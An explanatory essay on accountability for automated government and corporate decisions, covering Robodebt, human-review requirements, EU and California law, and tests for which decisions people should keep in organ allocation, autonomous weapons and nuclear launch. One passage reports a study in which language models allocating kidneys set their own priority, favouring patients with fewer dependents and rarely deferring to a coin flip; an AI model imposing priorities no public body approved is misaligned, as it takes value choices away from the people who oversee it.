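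Holding individuals to account took longer. A royal commission reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal". It found that Scott Morrison, who took the proposal to cabinet as a minister and later became prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled. He denies this. In 2024 the Public Service Commission found that 12 officials, including two former heads of departments, had broken the code of conduct 97 times between them, but it could punish only those who still worked for the government. The national anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate six people the royal commission had referred to it, then reversed that decision in February 2025.

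Taxpayers therefore paid nearly all of the money, and the people who designed and defended the program paid very little. This is common when a government is liable, and it is a reason not to treat compensation as a substitute for holding particular people accountable.

### Can a human reviewer take responsibility?

Governments most often respond to such failures by requiring a person to review the machine's decisions. Ben Green examined 41 such policies from around the world in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. Others emphasize that officials keep their discretion, or require officials' involvement to be "meaningful". The policies rarely cite evidence that people can provide the oversight required.

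Green argues that most of the evidence suggests people can't oversee a machine's decisions effectively. They sometimes rely too heavily on its advice and sometimes reject it for bad reasons, as most of the bail judges in Angelova's study did. More worryingly, he claims that human review makes matters worse, because an agency can adopt a faulty system more easily if it can promise that a person will check every result. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

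M. C. Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone". The operator absorbs the blame and protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude without reliable speed readings. They had little practice at this because the autopilot normally did it, yet much of the later discussion was about their errors.

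A person who acts as a crumple zone, taking the blame for a machine's failure, can also be at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. But Uber had also kept the car's automatic emergency braking off whenever the software was driving, and prosecutors decided not to charge the company. It can be fair to blame the driver but unfair that only she faced charges.

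Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a person really reviewed a decision. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues distinguish whether a person is involved in a decision from whether one appears to be. In "skeuomorphic humanity", people see a human decision-maker but a machine has full control. In "faux automation", a system looks automatic but a hidden person makes the decisions. Both make it hard for people to contest a decision, because they don't know what they are contesting, and hard for voters to judge whether they want automation at all. A caseworker who signs 300 computer-generated refusals a day is, for practical purposes, an example of skeuomorphic humanity, even though a person is involved.

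How often a reviewer disagrees with the machine doesn't show whether she is checking its decisions carefully. Suppose a program makes 10,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong, and a reviewer rejects 100. If she picks them at random, she will catch about one mistake and overturn about 99 correct decisions. If she reads carefully, she might catch all 100 mistakes. Her approval rate is 99% in both cases. An agency could tell the difference by including some decisions it knows to be wrong and counting how many she rejects.

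Green proposes that agencies do more of this kind of testing before they use an algorithm. An agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing, give evidence that any human oversight works, and have its case approved in a public review before going ahead. Adding a human reviewer wouldn't make an untrustworthy algorithm acceptable. Like the argument about delegation, the proposal makes the people who choose the system answerable for its decisions. It might have stopped Robodebt in 2015.

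But dropping individual review altogether would be a mistake, because reviewers can do more than second-guess a forecast. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues mention a program that classed pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk, because doctors had always given such patients better care, so fewer of them had died. A doctor who knows this can protect the patient in front of her. She can also report the problem so that the hospital corrects it for everyone. The Australian department failed to make that kind of general correction after it lost in the tribunal.

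### What the law required at the end of 2026

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organization relies on a contract or on consent, it must still let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

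Under official EU guidance, which Brennan-Marquez and colleagues quote, an organization can't escape this rule by having someone give every result token approval. The reviewer must have "the authority and competence to change the decision". Dutch judges applied a similar test after Uber deactivated four drivers whom its software had flagged for suspected fraud. According to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, the court found that Uber hadn't shown meaningful human intervention in three of the four cases. Nobody had heard those drivers' side, and Uber couldn't show that its reviewers had enough information or authority to change the outcome.

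SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a woman a score, and a lender then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman could have had no way to get an explanation, because the lender couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA would have had no duty to answer for the refusal. The court did not settle how strongly a lender must rely on the score for the rule to apply.

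The European Commission has proposed weakening Article 22. At present, a company that calls an automated decision necessary for a contract may have to explain why a person couldn't have made it just as well. Under the proposal, automation could still count as necessary even if a person could have decided just as well, which would have strengthened Uber's case. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that the member states' first compromise text appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). Talks can start only when the European Parliament also has a position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, so the original Article 22 remained in force.

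Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These conditions are sensible, but being aware of the tendency to over-rely on machines doesn't eliminate it.

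These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU adopted an amendment on 29 June 2026 that postponed them, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, which reported on the amendment while it was still a draft, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety rules.

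On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law that forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or fire someone. An employer who relies "primarily" on such a system must have a person corroborate the result. On paper, that person has a veto, because the employer can't use a result the reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The law, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), takes effect on 1 July 2027. It is narrower than a bill Newsom vetoed in 2025, which HR Dive reported would also have covered hiring and promotion.

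The corroboration can be weak. A reviewer may interview witnesses or read the employee's work, but she may also use the same data that the system used. If that data is about a different person, as in Catherine Taylor's background check, the reviewer could confirm the mistake. The law also doesn't define "primarily", and National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* predicts that this will lead to litigation. Employers will want to argue that their software was only one of several factors. But once someone shows that an employer used such a system in the decision, the employer has to prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules on review and notice.

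The penalty is $500 per violation. A company that fired 100 people without proper review would owe $50,000 if each dismissal counted as one violation, which may be less than the reviews would have cost. Public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages, though the law gives workers no separate right to sue.

An employer who relied primarily on the software must also tell the worker so in writing, state that a person corroborated the result, and name a contact who can tell her more. The worker then has someone to ask, which few recipients of Robodebt letters had. But the contact need not have reviewed the decision or have any power to change it.

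## Which tests have been proposed for decisions that should stay with people?

Laws such as California's require a person to take part in particular decisions, but legislators chose those decisions one at a time. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have proposed general tests for which decisions people should keep. Three cases show how the tests differ: choosing which patient gets a donated liver or kidney, choosing whom a weapon attacks, and deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons. Mistakes in all three can cause deaths, which no appeal can reverse.

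### Tasks that demand wisdom

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the chatbot ELIZA in 1966 and was troubled that users believed it was intelligent. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that nobody should give computers the work of judges or psychiatrists. He granted that computers might sometimes reach correct decisions, but always on grounds that no human being should accept. *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes his broader conclusion that, since nobody knows how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom".

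The word "now" suggests that people could hand over these tasks if computers ever became wise. Weizenbaum's claim about unacceptable bases allows no such exception, and Moor disputed it in 1979. Weizenbaum had treated computers as outsiders to human affairs, and Moor replied that outsiders may lack information but can be competent once they have it. For example, a computer may be very good at choosing treatments for bacterial infections even though it never gets one. Moor also found it unclear what "bases" meant. If Weizenbaum meant the justifications a computer gives, people can examine them, and a computer might conceivably support its rulings with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice. If he meant the computer's inner workings, he hadn't shown that these must always be unacceptable.

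People can also base decisions on unacceptable grounds. In the early 1960s, a committee of mostly lay volunteers in Seattle chose which patients with kidney failure would get dialysis, which was then very scarce. Its members considered factors such as income, marital status and church attendance. If Weizenbaum answered that wise people would have ignored these, his test would require the decision-maker to be wise rather than human, and hospitals have no agreed way to measure wisdom in people or machines.

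### Wanting to decide, deciding better and being able to override

Moor rejects three simpler rules, one of which is that computers should never make decisions that humans want to make. He grants that a computer that told people which shoe to put on first each morning would make their lives worse. But if a computer's diagnoses and treatments saved many more lives than doctors' did, he thinks there would be a powerful moral argument for letting it decide, even if people would rather decide themselves. The rule is especially weak when a mistake would harm someone other than the person who wants to decide. For example, a surgeon's enjoyment of choosing who gets a liver is hardly a reason for patients to accept more deaths.

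Another proposed rule is that computers should never make decisions that humans make more competently. Moor's counterexamples are factory work and long space voyages, which can be so boring or dangerous that sparing people from them justifies somewhat worse decisions. This exception does little to justify worse decisions when lives depend on them. For high-stakes decisions, *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* proposes that, outside special circumstances, people shouldn't use an algorithm unless it is significantly "better than human" at the task, because people who supervise a computer tend to become complacent, and if they stop checking its work, it has to be good enough without them.

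Moor rejects the remaining rule, that computers should never make decisions that humans can't override. He imagines that computers drive cars far more safely than people do, and that the accident rate rises sharply whenever passengers take over. In that case, he thinks, people should not be able to take over.

*Computers in control* (Kuflik, 1999) argues that people can reasonably defer to a machine that knows better, but can't reasonably give up what Kuflik calls background oversight. They must check from time to time that the machine is working as they intended, and be ready to withdraw its authority if it isn't. This is compatible with Moor's example, because Moor argues against overriding single decisions, while Kuflik wants people to be able to end the delegation. Passengers might have no steering wheel, for instance, while a regulator reviews the crash figures every month and can order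 the cars off the road.

Kuflik's article, reprinted in Weckert's *Computer Ethics* (2007), gives an example of what happens without such oversight. A software fault in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave a 66-year-old Texas patient a fatal overdose. The patient cried out in agony, but a technician denied that the machine could have burned him. Kuflik thinks staff should have been ready to respond to the patient and shut the machine down, but he doesn't conclude that they should have controlled the radiation by hand.

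His proposal works only if people can notice mistakes before they do too much harm. With self-driving cars, a regulator would probably see a rise in crashes after a few weeks. There may not be that much time in the other two cases, autonomous weapons and nuclear launch.

### Who decides the priorities in organ allocation?

Moor's own limit is that computers should never choose our basic goals and values or set the priorities among them. People judge every other decision by these, so if a computer changed them, for example by putting the welfare of computers above that of humans, people would have no further standard for checking the change. He thought this limit would leave a wide range of decisions open to computers, because people rarely change their basic goals.

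The UK's system for offering livers suggests that his limit covers more than he expected. Since 2018, after considering the most urgent patients, NHS Blood and Transplant has offered most livers from brain-dead donors to the adult with the highest "transplant benefit score". Software predicts how many days each patient would live over the next five years with the liver and without a transplant, and the score is the difference.

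Transplant researchers in Edinburgh examined these predictions in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity* in 2024. Among patients aged 60 or over, the median prediction was 263 days without a transplant and 1,599 days with one. Among those aged 25 to 49, it was 861 days without and 1,573 with. On those figures, an older patient gains 1,336 days and a younger one 712, so the older patient gets the liver. Yet the two groups were about equally ill by standard measures of liver disease.

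The score leaves out any survival beyond five years. Suppose the older patient would live for 12 years after a transplant and the younger one for 25, while the predictions without a transplant stay the same. Counting all those years, the older patient would gain about 11 years and the younger one about 23, which reverses their order. A longer horizon isn't necessarily better, because a younger patient can more often survive until another liver is available, and deaths on the waiting list fell after the scheme began. But someone has to decide how much urgent need matters compared with the length of life a transplant adds, and the choice of five years largely settles that, though it looks like a technical detail.

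Moor could reply that people chose the five years, so the computer didn't decide any values. Deborah Johnson's objection that values and computer decisions are too intertwined to separate still applies. But it doesn't imply that the software itself contains values, an idea Johnson and Verdicchio reject because values are things that people consider important. They suggest looking at the wider system, including the people and institutions around the software.

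On that view, the liver score reflects priorities that officials adopted, perhaps without seeing all the consequences. Johnson is probably right that nobody can list every value in advance and leave only calculation to the machine. But officials can test a formula on past patients, see whom it favors, and ask the public whether those priorities are acceptable. This would keep much of what Moor wanted, and would require people to approve both the goals they give a system and the priorities it produces.

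*Who Gets the Kidney?* tested how language models choose between patients when nobody sets the priorities. It gave the models 14 choices between two patients who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents, and compared their answers with those of people who had faced the same choices. The models usually matched the majority on age and drinking. But when the patients differed only in their dependents, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the one with fewer, while most people chose the one with more. The models also weighed the three facts against one another differently than people did.

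About 17% of people's answers went against the majority. When researchers put the questions to each model 60 times, between 0.2% and 6.2% of its answers did. The models also rarely chose to flip a coin. The researchers worry that such confident answers hide reasonable disagreement. But the comparison is a little unfair, because asking one model 60 times is more like questioning one person repeatedly than surveying a population. Consistency is also desirable in organ allocation, since patients with identical cases should get the same treatment.

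The result about dependents matters more. No public body decided that having children should count against a patient, so a hospital that used the model would be letting it set a priority, which Moor's rule forbids. Training the models further on a small number of human decisions brought them closer to people's choices, but it didn't fully reproduce people's uncertainty. The tests used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones might choose differently. (Under Chang's test, a machine should hand the choice back when two patients are on a par, which a model that is rarely undecided would fail to do.)

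### Putting the burden of proof on the developer

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, propose a test for predictive optimization, their term for using machine learning to predict individuals' futures and then make decisions about them. They think people should treat any use of it as illegitimate until the developer explains how it avoids a set of common flaws. They identified 47 such systems from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and examined eight of the most consequential.

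"Against Predictive Optimization" checks eight systems that use predictions to make decisions about people against seven objections. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision, and the predicted outcome may differ from the one that matters. The population may change after training, or the outcome may be too hard to predict. The system may work worse for some groups, people may have no way to contest its decisions, and they may learn to game it.

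The liver score nearly fits this description, since its formulas come from statistical models of past patients' survival. It also seems open to the objection about outcomes, because five-year survival isn't the same as the benefit of a transplant. The same four researchers criticized the scheme in a 2024 essay.

Doctors who reject the software, however, are still predicting who will die soonest if they give livers to the sickest patients. Only a lottery or a simple queue would avoid forecasts. Putting the burden of proof on developers makes more sense when the alternative is to leave people alone, as it may be with a system for detaining suspects. When somebody has to get the liver, the developer should only have to show that the software works better than the other ways of choosing.

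In a 2022 version of their paper, Wang and colleagues concluded that predictive optimization is "presumptively illegitimate". In the version published in 2024, they argue instead that it fails "on its own terms", meaning that it doesn't deliver the benefits that people claim for it. This is easier to defend, but developers could answer most of the objections by building a system that really was accurate, fair and efficient. People could still need a way to contest its decisions.

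### Decisions that a person must make

Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, argue that government has a "non-delegable core" of decisions that should stay with people however well machines perform. The core includes decisions that determine fundamental rights, use coercive power, have irreversible consequences, or need moral judgment that nobody could specify in advance. They argue that a person must be present in the act of making each of these decisions, because only a person can bear responsibility for it. They contrast this argument with Weizenbaum's, which they take to rest on computers' lack of compassion and wisdom.

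Engin and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people write the rules a machine follows, so its decisions are really human decisions. They reply that this fails in circumstances the rule-writers didn't foresee. The second is that another AI system could supervise the first, but they reply that there would still be no person supervising the last system. The objection they find strongest is that software can be more consistent than officials and easier to inspect and challenge. They accept this, but think these qualities improve the decisions without making anyone responsible for them.

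These replies don't fully rebut the proposal that whoever chose to delegate should be accountable for the results. A minister can be accountable for a scheme for allocating livers without choosing any of the patients. Unforeseen cases need a person, but a panel could hear those and leave the ordinary ones to the software. The categories are also very broad. A parking fine is coercive, yet few people would insist that an official consider each one personally. Engin and colleagues leave the exact boundaries in areas such as welfare and immigration for later work.

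They also describe what they call an accountability-capability paradox: the better a system performs, the harder it is to question its decisions and the greater the pressure to let it decide. This is plausible, but their example of Robodebt doesn't illustrate it well, because that program only averaged people's incomes and officials weren't deferring to its superior ability.

Their idea that some responsibility applies only to patterns is more useful for organ allocation. The disadvantage to younger patients is visible only across many offers, not in a single offer of a liver to a 62-year-old. Engin and colleagues think such patterns need an institution that can monitor and correct them. Such an institution would probably protect liver patients better than having a doctor confirm each offer.

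*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws on how American law controls expert agencies. Congress has a similar problem to someone who relies on an AI system, since an agency knows more than Congress does and may have different aims. The law therefore attaches conditions to the delegation. Congress has to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be especially explicit when it delegates questions of major importance. The agency has to consider the evidence, let the public comment on proposed rules, and give its true reasons, not ones it invents afterward. Courts can check whether these conditions were met even when they can't tell whether the decision was correct.

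Caputo writes about using AI to help govern AI, and calls his analysis preliminary, but the conditions also suit organ allocation well. A transplant authority could publish its aim, let patients comment on the five-year horizon before adopting it, and give each patient the reasons for their score. However, the reasons the software gives may not match how it produced the score. Caputo hopes researchers will learn to inspect AI systems more closely than anyone can inspect an official's mind.

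### Weapons that choose their targets

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Warships have long carried guns that can automatically shoot at incoming missiles, which may arrive too fast for a sailor to approve every shot. A drone that searches a town for enemy fighters is a harder case, because it has to distinguish a fighter from a farmer carrying a rifle.

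The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that such weapons might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, partly because they wouldn't act out of fear or revenge. If he is right, Moor's approach would favor using them, as long as people chose the aims. But it would be hard to show that he is right. Often nobody establishes who the dead were after an attack, so there is no reliable record of the weapon's mistakes. Enemies would also try to fool the weapon, so one that did well in tests could do much worse in battle.

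The oversight Kuflik wants also depends on how mistakes are distributed over time. Suppose 1,000 drones each carry out one attack a day, and 1% of attacks kill a civilian by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, about ten civilians die each day, and a commander who learns of this can ground the drones. If the mistakes all come from a fault that affects every drone on one day in a hundred, the average is the same, but 1,000 civilians could die before anyone reacts. Human soldiers rarely all make the same mistake on the same day.

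For Engin and colleagues, killing someone is coercive and irreversible, so a person must decide on each attack. Having a person decide doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes. In 2003, an American Patriot missile system near the Iraqi border misidentified a British jet as an enemy missile, and its operators fired, killing both crew members. Engin and colleagues could accept such mistakes, since their concern, like the one behind the responsibility gap, is that someone answers for the deaths. But operators with less than a minute to decide can easily be blamed for the system's error.

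Caputo suggests that people might need to design the rules for autonomous military AI, or closely oversee any AI that designs them. This is less demanding than requiring a person to approve each attack. The objections to predictive optimization mostly don't apply here, since recognizing a tank doesn't involve predicting anyone's future, but they would apply to a weapon that targeted people because their movements suggested they were going to attack.

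As of October 2026, no treaty specifically restricted autonomous weapons, though the ordinary laws of war apply to whoever uses them. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended that states ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and restrict the rest. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution calling for further talks, and three voted against. In November 2025, 156 countries supported a similar resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee, but the United States and Russia were among the few that opposed it.

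The main negotiations take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions require consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. The negotiating group had until the end of 2026 to draft elements of an agreement, and was due to report to a review conference that November. Meanwhile, countries set their own rules. A 2023 US Defense Department directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which need not mean that a person approves each attack.

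### Launching nuclear weapons

Moor noted in 1979 that computers already played a part in decisions about launching missiles, and warned against trusting claims about the computers' competence without rigorous tests. The relevant tests aren't available for a decision to launch. No country has ever had to decide whether to answer a nuclear attack, so neither people nor machines have a record to compare.

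Even a very accurate warning system could be wrong most times it raises an alarm. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any day is one in a million, and the system detects every attack but raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. It is right on 99.99% of days, but false alarms are about 100 times as common as attacks, so only about 1% of alarms are real. A machine that launched at every alarm would almost certainly start a war by mistake before it responded to a real attack.

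Something like this happened on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. He was right, and sunlight reflecting off clouds had apparently triggered the warning. One case doesn't show that officers generally judge better than software, and programmers could now include Petrov's reason in a warning system. But the next false alarm may have a cause nobody has thought of, and there might be no chance to learn from it.

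Oversight after the fact is useless for a launch system, because withdrawing the system after its first mistake would be too late. A regulator, by contrast, can withdraw self-driving cars after a bad month. Kuflik includes doomsday machines among the cases in which people must not give up their oversight.

The best argument for automatic launch is that it deters attacks. An enemy that hopes to kill a country's leaders before they can respond has less reason to attack if a machine will respond for them. In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin made a similar argument for an American system that uses AI. The Soviet Union built a system for this purpose, called Perimeter, but reportedly left the final launch decision to officers in a bunker. As the ferry example showed, however, a threat this destructive makes sense only if mistakes are almost impossible.

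On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and, according to the White House, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States, Britain and France had made similar commitments in 2022. The statement with China isn't a treaty, has no means of verification, and doesn't define human control. It would allow software to process the warnings and recommend a response. A president who had ten minutes to decide and saw only the software's conclusion would control the launch but have little basis for disagreeing with the software.

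### Where the tests agree and conflict

The table shows what each test implies for the three cases, and whether it becomes less restrictive as machines become more accurate.

| Test | Donated organs | Attacks on people | Nuclear launch | Less restrictive as accuracy improves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tasks that demand wisdom | A person decides | A person decides | A person decides | No |
| No choice of basic values or priorities | Software may apply priorities that people approve | Software may decide if it does better | Nobody can show that software does better | Yes |
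| People keep the power to end the delegation | Software may decide, with regular review | Only if people can stop it in time | A person decides | Partly |
| Software must be significantly better than people | Software may decide if it meets this standard | Software may decide if it meets this standard | Nobody can show that it does | Yes |
| Developer must answer the objections to prediction | Not until the developer does so | Usually doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Mostly |
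| Non-delegable core | A person decides | A person decides | A person decides | No |
| Conditions from administrative law | Software may decide, with clear aims, reasons and public comment | People design the rules or closely oversee them | At least as strict as for attacks on people | Partly |

None of the tests supports letting a machine launch nuclear weapons. The machine fails Moor's test because nobody can demonstrate its competence, Kuflik's because nobody could correct a mistake, and Engin and colleagues' because no person would have made the decision. The conclusion is unusually secure, since someone can reject two of these arguments and still accept it because of the third.

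The tests conflict most over who should receive donated organs. Suppose software that ranked patients by an approved formula would save 40 more lives a year than doctors choosing case by case. Moor would let the software decide. Engin and colleagues would want a person to make each decision, although they also think that governments fail the public when they decline to use a system that would help. Their paper gives no way to weigh that failure against the loss of a human decision-maker. If officials answer for the formula, watch for unfair patterns and hear exceptional cases, it is hard to justify letting 40 more patients die each year so that a person can make each decision.

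Autonomous weapons are between these two cases. Shooting down a missile over the sea resembles organ allocation because people can set the rule in advance and test it many times. Choosing which people to kill in a town is more like a nuclear launch because the evidence is poor and mistakes may be impossible to stop in time. A single rule for all autonomous weapons would therefore probably be too strict for some or too lenient for others.

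As machines become more accurate, Moor's approach and the better-than-human standard allow more delegation, and developers can answer more of the objections to predictive optimization. The conditions from administrative law remain useful for longer, since an expert that is usually right can still pursue the wrong aim. Weizenbaum's test and the non-delegable core would keep a person deciding however accurate the machine became. Anyone who defends them has to explain how many avoidable deaths they would accept to keep a person deciding, and neither Weizenbaum nor Engin and colleagues set a limit.
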